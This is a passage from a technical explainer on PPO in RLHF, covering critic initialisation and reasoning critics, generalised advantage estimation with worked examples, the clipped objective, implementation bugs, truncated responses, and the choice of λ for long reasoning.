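A critic with its own network can have its own learning rate, which is usually higher than the policy's. Zheng and colleagues used $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the policy, a ratio of about three. The higher rate helps the critic learn a new task and then keep up with the changing policy. The policy's rate is lower because a policy that changes quickly soon leaves the range where the reward model is reliable.

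The critic can also make more passes over each batch than the policy does. NVIDIA's library has a separate setting for this and completes all the critic's updates before starting the policy's. The extra passes only help from the next batch onwards, because the algorithm computes the current batch's advantages before either network changes.

The critic can also be warmed up before the policy starts training. For the first few iterations (ten in one of NVIDIA's examples), the policy generates responses and the reward model scores them as usual, but only the critic trains. The policy is frozen, so the critic has a fixed function to learn. Without a warm-up, the first advantages partly reflect the critic's starting errors, and if the algorithm bootstraps, those errors bias the policy's gradient. VC-PPO, a 2025 variant of PPO for long reasoning, pretrains the critic for this reason.

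A warm-up uses batches that don't improve the policy. NVIDIA's library can load a critic from an earlier run, so that not every run needs a full warm-up. It loads only the weights and resets the optimiser, because the optimiser's running averages describe the earlier run's gradients. A short warm-up can still help adjust the critic to the new run's responses.

Zheng and colleagues tested these choices in 2023 on a 7-billion-parameter model, using part of their Chinese dialogue data and the PPO-max recipe. They started the critic from the reward model, from the supervised model with a random output layer, or from a critic trained alone until its loss approached zero. Starting from the reward model or the supervised model gave similar results, differing only in stability early in training. Pretraining the critic made training more stable, and they recommended it instead of the usual gradual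 increase in the learning rate. The policy's starting point mattered much more. Without supervised fine-tuning beforehand, PPO severely damaged the policy's ability to write.

These findings rest on training curves from one model size, in runs that the researchers stopped once they had seen enough to compare the methods. The curves can show that training was steady, but Zheng and colleagues warn that neither rewards nor losses reliably indicate the quality of the responses. Their rule of stopping when the loss approaches zero is also puzzling, because on fresh responses this can happen only if almost every ending of a prefix earns about the same return. In practice, they probably stopped when the loss had become small.

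### Critics that reason before they predict

Better initialization doesn't help if the network can't represent the value function. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this is part of the problem with ordinary critics. To predict whether a half-finished proof will succeed, a critic may have to work through much of the remaining proof, but it has only one pass through a fixed number of layers to do so.

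The formal argument uses two classes of problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, possibly through a long chain of steps. TC⁰ contains those that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, with much of the work done in parallel. Most researchers believe TC⁰ is strictly smaller than P, though nobody has proved it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰. Earlier work by Feng and Zhong constructed decision processes whose value function is as hard to compute as any problem in P. If the two classes differ, no one-pass critic can represent such a function, however many parameters it has. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can solve every problem in P if it can write enough of them.

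The theorem is far from practice. It is about exact values on specially constructed problems, while PPO needs only useful approximations on ordinary prompts. It is also about the value of the optimal policy, while PPO's critic predicts the value of the current one. Another difference, which Shan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the theory allows a polynomial amount of reasoning, while their critic is limited to 1,024 tokens.

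The GenAC method keeps the language model's normal output layer. The critic receives the problem, the partial solution, and the policy's size and recent average success rate. It writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then a whole number from 0 to 10, which the algorithm divides by 10. Doing this at every token would take too much compute, so the algorithm splits each response into segments of about 120 tokens and uses one prediction per segment. The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning with the policy frozen, and its reward is $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the observed result and $\hat v$ is the prediction. Maximising this reward minimises the squared error.

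To study the critic separately from the rest of PPO, Shan and colleagues trained one-pass critics and reasoning critics to predict one fixed value function, that of the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. The critics ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. They were tested on 14,190 partial solutions to 1,024 problems, with the true value of each partial solution estimated from 16 continuations. One-pass critics had about the same error at every size, and their error varied sharply between seeds. Reasoning critics had lower error at every size, became more accurate with size, and varied less between seeds.

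In a comparison across datasets, the mean squared error was 0.067 for the one-pass critic and 0.053 for the reasoning critic, a reduction of 20%. Noise from using only 16 continuations adds at most 0.016 to each figure, so the true reduction is somewhat larger. On three datasets that the critics had not trained on, the reduction was between 39% and 53%. The reasoning critic also picked the best of eight candidate segments 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the one-pass critic and 12.5% for random choice.

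The flat error across sizes is consistent with the argument that a one-pass critic can't represent the function. But if that were the only problem, every seed should end near the same error. The large differences between seeds suggest that training often fails to find the best weights available. The reasoning critic also used far more computation per prediction, and its prompt included the policy's size and success rate. Removing that information raised the error only from 0.051 to 0.058, so it explains little of the reasoning critic's lead. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning helps but doesn't establish why.

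Shan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps with each of four methods and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. RLOO, like GRPO, uses a group baseline, but leaves the response being scored out of the average.

| Method | Source of the baseline | Runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group average | 3 | 49.96% |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses | 1 | 49.93% |
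| VC-PPO | Pretrained one-pass critic | 3 | 50.85% |
| GenAC | Reasoning critic | 1 | 51.90% |

GenAC's lead over the one-pass critic is about one percentage point, from a single run, and the best VC-PPO run reached 51.23%. Most of the lead comes from two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and VC-PPO's average was slightly higher on three of the six benchmarks. The much better value estimates improved the policy only modestly. The methods ran for the same number of steps, but an iteration of GenAC takes about 2.1 times as much computation as one of ordinary PPO and 3.8 times as much as one of GRPO.

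Using such a critic in RLHF would require changes beyond the dataset. GenAC's rewards came from checking the final answer, so its critic could estimate the probability of success by looking for mistakes in the solution. A reward model's score has no natural scale from 0 to 10. The reward model may also give a wrong answer a high score, in which case a critic that reasons well about correctness would predict the wrong return.

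## Computing advantages and updating the policy

By this stage every token has a reward and every partial response has a prediction from the critic. PPO combines them into an advantage for each token, starting from the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction, and $V = 0$ after the response ends. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.50 before a token and 0.80 after it, and the token's KL penalty is 0.10. With $\gamma = 1$, the TD error is −0.10 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.20.

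If the critic's predictions were exactly right, each token's TD error would equal its advantage, which in the earlier yes-or-no example was 0.225 for "Yes" and −0.675 for "No". The Bellman equation requires the TD errors at every state to average zero over the policy's choices, but individual errors can be nonzero. A large TD error on one sampled token therefore doesn't prove that the critic is wrong.

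### Generalized advantage estimation

A single TD error relies on the critic for everything after the next token. The algorithm can instead use $k$ observed rewards before it turns to the critic:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big[\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l r_{t+l}\Big] + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l}$$

The second equality holds because each intermediate prediction appears in the sum of TD errors once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

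The four-token response from earlier has rewards of −0.05, 0.02, −0.10 and 0.97. Suppose the critic predicts 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.80 for the text before each token, and $\gamma = 1$. The first token then has four possible advantage estimates.

| Rewards used | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 − 0.05 + 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.60 − 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.60 − 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.10 + 0.80 | 0.07 |
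| 4 | −0.60 − 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.10 + 0.97 | 0.24 |

The estimates differ even in sign. Those that use few rewards depend heavily on the critic, and those that use many depend on how the rest of this response happened to turn out.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, take a weighted average of all the estimates instead of choosing one. Each extra reward multiplies the weight by $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1. They write the average as an infinite series. A response is finite, so *To Critic Or Not To Critic* gives the weight left over to the estimate that uses every reward. With $D$ tokens remaining, the weights $w_k$ and the resulting average are

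$$w_k = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1} & \text{if } k < D \\ \lambda^{D-1} & \text{if } k = D \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\, \hat A_t^{(k)}$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$ the four weights in the example are 0.050, 0.048, 0.045 and 0.857, and the average is 0.205.

This formula has a much simpler form. The TD error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that uses more than $l$ rewards, so its total weight, apart from the discount, is

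$$(1-\lambda)\big(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots + \lambda^{D-2}\big) + \lambda^{D-1} = \big(\lambda^l - \lambda^{D-1}\big) + \lambda^{D-1} = \lambda^l$$

and the average becomes

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{D-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the first term survives, and the advantage is one TD error. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$ the sum telescopes:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{D-1} \big[r_{t+l} + V(s_{t+l+1}) - V(s_{t+l})\big] = G_t - V(s_t)$$

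The critic's later predictions all cancel, so the critic serves only as a baseline, and the policy gradient is correct on average even if its predictions are inaccurate.

Below $\lambda = 1$ this guarantee fails unless the critic is exact. Let $e(s)$ be the critic's error at state $s$. The TD error is then off by $\gamma e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$. The $e(s_t)$ term doesn't depend on the token chosen, so it doesn't bias the update on average. The $\gamma e(s_{t+1})$ term does, so a critic that overrates the state reached by some token leads PPO to favour that token. In the full GAE sum, $V(s_{t+1})$ has a weight of $\gamma(1-\lambda)$, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$ about 5% of this error remains. More samples reduce noise but not this bias, and Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse because it can make training settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

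Accepting some bias can still improve the estimate by reducing noise. With an exact critic, every later TD error averages zero whatever the current token is, so including it adds only noise. Schulman and colleagues describe the TD errors as reshaped rewards. The original reward comes at the end of the response, but a good critic's predictions change soon after the token responsible, and $\lambda$ discounts changes that come much later. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error 20 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.36.

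### Working backwards through the response

Taking the first term out of the sum leaves the next token's advantage multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}$$

One pass from the last token to the first therefore computes every advantage. This version also computes the critic's training targets:

```
next_value = 0
advantage = 0
for t = T down to 1:
    delta = reward[t] + gamma * next_value - value[t]
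    advantage = delta + gamma * lambda * advantage
    A[t] = advantage
    target[t] = advantage + value[t]
    next_value = value[t]
```

For the example, with $\gamma = 1$, it gives these results.

| Token | Reward | Value before token | TD error (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 0.163 | 0.19 |
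| 3 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.362 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.17 |

The second token's advantage changes sign at a $\lambda$ of about 0.6. The critic's prediction fell from 0.70 to 0.50 after this token, so at $\lambda = 0$ PPO would make the token less likely. The response then turned out better than the critic had predicted, so at $\lambda = 1$ the token's advantage is positive and PPO would make it more likely. We can't tell from a single response which sign is right. The critic's prediction after the second token may have been too low, or the second token may have made the response worse and later tokens made up for it.

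Suppose the critic's prediction before the third token, $V(s_3)$, rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and nothing else changes. At $\lambda = 0$, the second token's advantage moves from −0.18 to 0.07, so PPO now makes the token more likely. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it moves only from 0.163 to 0.176, and at $\lambda = 1$ it stays at 0.19. The third token's advantage falls by 0.25 at every $\lambda$, because $V(s_3)$ is its baseline.

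### The critic's targets

The critic's target is the advantage plus the old prediction. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the observed return, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is the reward plus the next prediction. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the four targets are 0.805, 0.863, 0.862 and 0.97. All four are above the critic's old predictions because the response did better than predicted at every point.

The critic's targets need not use the same $\lambda$ as the advantages. In their robot simulations, Schulman and colleagues trained the critic on observed returns. They also tried targets that include the critic's own predictions and noticed no difference in performance.

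The algorithm has to compute the advantages before it updates the critic. If the critic trained first and fitted this response perfectly, its predictions would equal the four returns, 0.84, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.97. The first TD error would then be −0.05 + 0.89 − 0.84 = 0, and the other three would also be 0. The policy would learn nothing from the response. Schulman and colleagues use this extreme case to explain why updating the critic first would add bias.

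### The clipped objective

PPO takes several steps on each batch, but after the first step the batch no longer comes from the current policy. To correct for this, it uses the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability under the policy that generated it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The simplest objective is the average of $\rho_t \hat A_t$. Before the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient of this objective is the ordinary policy gradient. Later steps can go wrong, because the objective keeps rising as the policy raises the probability of a token with a positive advantage, however far it has already moved. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore maximise

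$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Two of the advantages in the example are 0.36 (the third token at $\lambda = 0.95$) and −0.18 (the second at $\lambda = 0$). Suppose each token had a probability of 0.40 when the policy generated it and now has a probability of 0.50 or 0.30.

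| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.25 | 0.450 | 0.432 | Clipped | None |
| 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.270 | 0.288 | Unclipped | Becomes more likely |
| −0.18 | 0.75 | −0.135 | −0.144 | Clipped | None |
| −0.18 | 1.25 | −0.225 | −0.216 | Unclipped | Becomes less likely |

In the first row, the policy has already raised the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20%. The clipped term no longer depends on the weights, so its gradient is zero. In the second row, the probability of the same token has fallen, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, and the full gradient still pushes it back up. When the advantage is negative, the same reasoning applies with the directions reversed.

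Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further outside the range, but it doesn't keep the ratio inside. One large step can move it outside. Updates for other tokens can also push it further out because they change the same weights, and the clipped token contributes no gradient to pull it back.

The limit is relative, so it restricts rare tokens most in absolute terms. A token's probability can rise from 0.50 to 0.60 before its gradient disappears, but a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Lambert warns that this can keep the policy from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key step in an argument. NVIDIA's example configuration raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8. It also adds a second clip for tokens with a negative advantage, whose term in the objective otherwise has no lower bound. The gradient for such a token is zero once its ratio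 exceeds 10.

The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues obtained an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without any limit the average was −0.39, although a very bad score on one task made it negative. They also tested a penalty on the KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch, which scored 0.74 at best. This penalty is different from the one on drift from the reference model. The results show that repeated steps need some limit, but the policies had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the results can't establish the best $\epsilon$ for a language model.

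### Normalising the advantages

Before computing this objective, many implementations subtract the batch mean from the advantages and divide by the standard deviation. According to Lambert, this keeps the gradient at a similar size from batch to batch, even if one batch has unusually high or low rewards.

If the four advantages at $\lambda = 0.95$ were a whole batch, their mean would be 0.225 and their standard deviation 0.080. The normalised advantages would be −0.25, −0.77, 1.70 and −0.68. All four were positive before, and now PPO would make three of the tokens less likely. Over many responses this evens out, because subtracting one number from every advantage works like a constant baseline and hardly changes the expected gradient. (It changes it slightly because each token contributes to the mean.)

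### Averaging the loss and reusing the batch

The algorithm then combines the objectives of all the tokens into one number, and the method affects how much each token counts. One method averages within each response and then across responses, so a token in a 4-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 40-token response. If both responses are bad, the long one receives a weaker correction per token, which can encourage long-winded answers. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch, as NVIDIA's example does, gives each token the same weight, but long responses then dominate the result. Lambert's book also describes dividing each response's sum by the maximum length, which also weights all tokens equally.

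Generating the batch takes a lot of compute, so PPO usually trains on it more than once. The advantages and targets stay fixed, and at each step the algorithm recomputes only the policy's probabilities and the critic's predictions. NVIDIA's example makes four passes. In his lecture, Lambert gives two to six as a common range and warns that beyond about six the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the data.

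With a single step on the whole batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with GAE. The InstructGPT runs made a single pass over each batch but divided it into eight minibatches, so the ratios could differ from 1 from the second minibatch onwards.

The ratios can also differ from 1 before any training step. Many systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. In the remedy Lambert describes, the training program recomputes the old probabilities, so that PPO's ratio measures only the change in the policy. A second ratio then corrects for the difference between the programs, with an upper limit (2 in the Open Instruct library) so that a few tokens can't dominate the update. The limit makes this correction slightly biased but much less noisy.

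### Errors that don't stop training

Lambert considers silent bugs the hardest in this kind of training. The program runs and the loss may even fall, but the policy learns the wrong thing.

Many of these mistakes involve the mask, an array that marks which positions hold tokens the policy generated. Without it, the policy's loss includes the prompt, and the critic trains on padding, the filler that makes all the responses in a batch equally long. Padding can also distort normalisation. If four padding positions with an advantage of zero are added to the example, the normalised advantages become 0.74, 0.40, 1.98 and 0.46, all positive, whereas three were negative without the padding. The PPO code printed in Lambert's book has this bug because it takes the mean and standard deviation over the whole array, while the code in his lecture selects the response tokens first.

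Conversations with several turns need a further precaution, because text from a user or a tool separates the policy's own tokens. If such text came between the second and third tokens of the example and the code reset its running totals to zero there, the second token's TD error would be 0.02 + 0 − 0.70 = −0.68 instead of −0.18, as if the response had ended. NVIDIA's library avoids this by keeping the totals unchanged while it passes over text the policy didn't write.

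Positions can also be off by one. A language model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the code has to shift the outputs against the tokens, and the mask along with them, before it looks up probabilities. The critic's predictions also have to be aligned with the tokens. If the code subtracts the prediction made after each token instead of the one before it, then at $\lambda = 1$ the second token's advantage rises from 0.19 to 0.39 and the third's falls from 0.37 to 0.07. The third token loses most of its credit for raising the critic's prediction from 0.50 to 0.80, because the baseline already includes that increase.

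Another mistake is to use stored probabilities instead of the current ones, which keeps the ratio near 1. Lambert recommends watching the share of tokens that the clip affects. A share of zero over several passes suggests this kind of error, and a share above 50% means the policy is changing too fast.

### Responses that stop before they end

The backward pass starts with a next value of zero, which is right only if the response has ended. Suppose generation stopped after the third token of the example, before the response could receive a score. If the code treats the response as finished, the third token's TD error is −0.10 + 0 − 0.50 = −0.60. If it instead uses the critic's prediction for the text so far as the next value, the TD error is −0.10 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.20. At $\lambda = 0.95$, using the prediction also changes the first token's advantage from −0.66 to 0.06.

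*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues for the second treatment when the limit isn't part of the task. In a grid-world test, an agent that kept bootstrapping from the state it had reached at the time limit learned always to head for the most rewarding goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. With PPO and GAE, continuing to bootstrap from the last state is the only change the method needs. PPO's original version already worked this way, because it collected segments of fixed length and used the critic's prediction at the end of each. (The 2017 paper misprints the last exponent in its formula as $T-t+1$. It should be $T-t-1$.)

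With bootstrapping at a cut-off, however, the critic's final prediction no longer cancels, even at $\lambda = 1$, where the advantage becomes the observed rewards plus that prediction minus the baseline. A critic that overestimates the value of unfinished text would then reward the policy for never finishing. If users will face the same length limit, an unfinished answer is a failure, and it makes sense to treat the cut-off as an ending with a penalty. Lambert's code does this, marking a truncated response as finished only if it receives a penalty.

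The penalty can also discourage sound reasoning. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on problems with checkable answers, where a response that reached the length limit scored zero. In one run with a limit of 8K tokens, about 40% of the responses reached it at the start of training, and their advantages were negative even if the reasoning so far was sound. The developers tried masking the advantages of truncated responses, and with one such mask, training accuracy on the finished responses kept rising. But a mask also removes the pressure to finish within the limit. NVIDIA's example keeps truncated responses in the loss and applies a penalty of up to 1 to responses that run into the last 2,048 tokens before a limit of 14,336.

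Some systems stop responses early so that training doesn't have to wait for the longest ones. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) extends GAE to compute advantages for partly generated responses, using the same sum up to the last token generated so far. This lets the policy learn from the beginning of a response before the rest is generated.

Storing several responses end to end can cause another error, because the value after a response's last token belongs to a different response, as *rl-triton* (2026), a paper on fast GPU code for these calculations, points out. If the response truly ended, the code should use zero instead of that value, and if it was cut off, the code needs a separate prediction for the unfinished text. In both cases the code must also reset the running advantage, or credit from one response will leak into the one stored before it.

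## Choosing how far to rely on the critic's predictions

The user chooses λ in the GAE formula. Lowering it reduces variance but lets errors in the critic's predictions bias the update, whereas at λ = 1 a poor critic only adds noise. RLHF implementations commonly use 0.95. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces this value to work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards accumulate over an episode and returns vary widely. A language model instead receives a single score, possibly thousands of tokens after the choice that determined it.

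### Variance saved and weight lost

With $D$ tokens remaining, the final score enters the advantage only through the last TD error, whose weight is $\lambda^{D-1}$ when $\gamma = 1$. The critic's later predictions have net weights of $(1-\lambda)$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2$ and so on, which sum to $1-\lambda^{D-1}$. The final score and the later predictions therefore have a total weight of 1, and $\lambda$ determines how that weight is divided between them.

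The saving in variance is easiest to calculate for an exact critic. Suppose the final score has a variance of 1, there is no KL penalty, and each of the $T$ tokens in a response settles an equal part of the uncertainty. An exact critic's TD errors are uncorrelated, so each has a variance of $1/T$, and the variance of the first token's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat A_1] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{l=0}^{T-1}\lambda^{2l} = \frac{1-\lambda^{2T}}{T\,(1-\lambda^2)}$$

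| λ | Score's weight at first token, 100 tokens | Variance, 100 tokens | Score's weight at first token, 10,000 tokens | Variance, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 2 × 10⁻²²³ | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, the advantage of the first token in a 100-token response has a tenth of the variance, but 99.4% of the weight is on the critic's predictions instead of the score. In a 10,000-token response, the score has practically no effect on the first token's advantage at λ = 0.95 or 0.99.

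For the early tokens of a long response, this loss of weight leaves almost nothing in the advantage that could correct the critic's mistakes. If the critic were exact, this would do no harm, and λ = 0 would be the best choice.

### The case against bootstrapping in RLHF

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that accepting bias to reduce variance further isn't worthwhile in RLHF, because variance is already low. PPO reduces variance because policies in games and robotics start out random and their gradients are very noisy. A language model starts from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so only a few tokens are likely at each step. After the first position, a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gave about 60% of the probability to the most likely token and more than 90% to the top 16.

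However, concentrated probabilities don't guarantee low variance. If the most probable token had a 60% chance at every step, only about one in 20 trillion 60-token responses would contain the most probable token at every step. Responses to the same prompt can therefore differ a great deal, and so can their scores.

Ahmadian and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing λ directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's HH dialogue data, using a reward model learned from human comparisons, and set λ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 or 1. The training reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction in λ. In the same setting, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it slightly improved the reward.

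They then compared PPO with three simpler methods. Vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic as a baseline but uses λ = 1 and drops PPO's probability ratio and clipping. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a running average of past rewards, so it needs no critic. RLOO also needs no critic, because it subtracts the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with reference summaries or with the responses people had preferred in the dialogue data.

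| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

PPO and vanilla policy gradient both have a critic, and clipping made little difference, so the performance gap between them probably comes mainly from bootstrapping. REINFORCE did as well as vanilla policy gradient or slightly better, so the critic's separate prediction for each token brought no visible benefit in these runs.

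However, the PPO runs may not have been a strong comparison. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote dialogue responses averaging only 16.5 tokens, against 39 with vanilla policy gradient and 61 with RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO, and a better-tuned run might have avoided such short answers. All the win rates also come from a model acting as judge, and the researchers didn't examine whether the policies exploited errors in the reward model. The sweep of λ had no setting between 0.95 and 1, the range that gave the best results for long responses in later work.

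### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues studied much longer responses, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B mainly on competition mathematics problems. A written rule gave each final answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, and there was no KL penalty. With ordinary PPO, using λ = 0.95 and a critic initialized from a reward model, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell early in training.

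Yuan and colleagues attributed the problem to initialising the critic from their reward model, which gave lower scores to less complete text. The critic therefore predicted steadily rising values through a response, so almost every token appeared to improve it. The earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages, and the researchers concluded that the policy learned to favour these tokens and so write shorter responses.

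An inflated advantage that is the same for every possible next token would cancel on average, so this account needs one more step. The token that ends the response is the exception, because the algorithm sets the value after it to zero and doesn't ask the critic. Suppose every response to a prompt scores 0, whether it is short or long, and the critic's predictions rise evenly from −2 to 0 over 100 tokens. Halfway through, the critic predicts −1. If the policy ends the response there, the advantage is 0 − (−1) = 1. If it continues to the end, each TD error is 0.02, and at λ = 0.95 the advantage is

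$$0.02 \times \frac{1-0.95^{50}}{1-0.95} \approx 0.37$$

Both true advantages are zero, but PPO would favour stopping. At λ = 1 the 50 TD errors add up to 1, the same as for stopping, so the false preference disappears. This explanation would also fit the short responses in *Back to Basics*, but nobody tested it on those runs.

The second problem Yuan and colleagues identified is that the critic can't easily correct its own errors. In ordinary PPO, the critic's targets use the same λ as the advantages, so the final score's weight in the targets also shrinks with distance from the end of the response. A critic that stored every prediction separately would first learn the outcome for roughly the last 20 tokens, then for the 20 before them, and would need about 500 rounds to reach the start of a 10,000-token response. A network can learn faster because it generalises between positions, but its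 early targets still consist almost entirely of its own predictions, including the errors it started with.

Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

- It pretrains the critic on observed returns, with the policy frozen, before PPO begins.
- It uses separate values of λ. The critic's targets use λ = 1, so the score reaches every token at full weight, while the policy's advantages keep a λ below 1.

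The two networks can use different values because noise affects them differently. The critic fits an average by regression, so noise in its targets tends to average out over many responses. A noisy advantage directly raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the policy has just sampled.

With responses limited to 8K tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. Pretraining the critic for longer didn't always help. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with one pretrained for 100 and 25.1% with one pretrained for 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the last critic had overfitted.

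They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. GPQA consists of science questions and Codeforces of programming problems.

| Policy's λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% | 48.1% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% | 48.3% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 46.9% | 8.4% |

This result limits the conclusion of *Back to Basics*. With long responses and a pretrained critic, some bootstrapping in the policy's advantages helped considerably, although the best value of λ was still close to 1.

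The evidence for the critic's own λ is less clear. Yuan and colleagues report a run without separate λ values for the policy and critic. It scored 29.4% on AIME and 46.9% on GPQA, the same as the last row of the table, though the Codeforces figures differ. The run probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it measures how much a policy λ of 1 lowers the scores, not the effect of training the critic on its own predictions.

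They also claim that the policy can use a critic trained with any λ without additional bias, but their derivation shows this only for the prediction that serves as the baseline. It doesn't cover the later predictions, which enter the advantage when the policy's λ is below 1. Using separate values of λ for the critic and the policy can make the critic more accurate, which reduces the bias from these later predictions but doesn't remove it.

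### Open-Reasoner-Zero and the choice of λ = 1

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, chose λ = 1 for the same kind of task. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with ordinary PPO, no KL penalty, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They started the critic from the base language model with a random output layer and did not pretrain it separately. Training was stable, and the 32-billion model solved 48.1% of the AIME 2024 problems. When they used λ = 0.95 for comparison, the reward rose more slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable.

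The untrained critic did no lasting damage here, which makes sense because at λ = 1 it can't bias the policy. It is harder to explain why λ = 1 worked well for Hu and colleagues but poorly for Yuan and colleagues. This may be because Hu and colleagues averaged each policy step over 8,192 responses, which removes much of the noise that bootstrapping is meant to reduce. They also tested only 0.95 as an alternative, so a value such as 0.99 might have done better than 1.

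### Adapting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ covers a fixed number of tokens, so it gives the final score much more weight in a short response than in a long one. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, instead make the number of tokens proportional to the length $L$ of the response. The weights of the TD errors, 1, λ, λ² and so on, add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. Setting this sum to $\alpha L$ gives

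$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

For a long response, the final score's weight at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length.

Yue and colleagues motivate the rule by noting that at λ = 0.95 the score's weight after 100 tokens is only 0.006. But they set α to 0.05, which makes the weight at the first token about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so the score still has almost no influence at the start of a response. The rule spreads the TD errors over about 5% of the response instead of over 20 tokens. For responses of fewer than 400 tokens, this gives a λ below 0.95, and at 20 tokens λ reaches zero. Anyone applying this α to ordinary chat responses would therefore rely on the critic more heavily than with λ = 0.95.

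Later papers used larger values. Qi and colleagues settled on 0.4. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1.5 to train models that call tools while solving problems.

| α | Chosen by | λ at 100 tokens | λ at 10,000 tokens | Score's weight at first token of a long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | 0.800 | 0.99800 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
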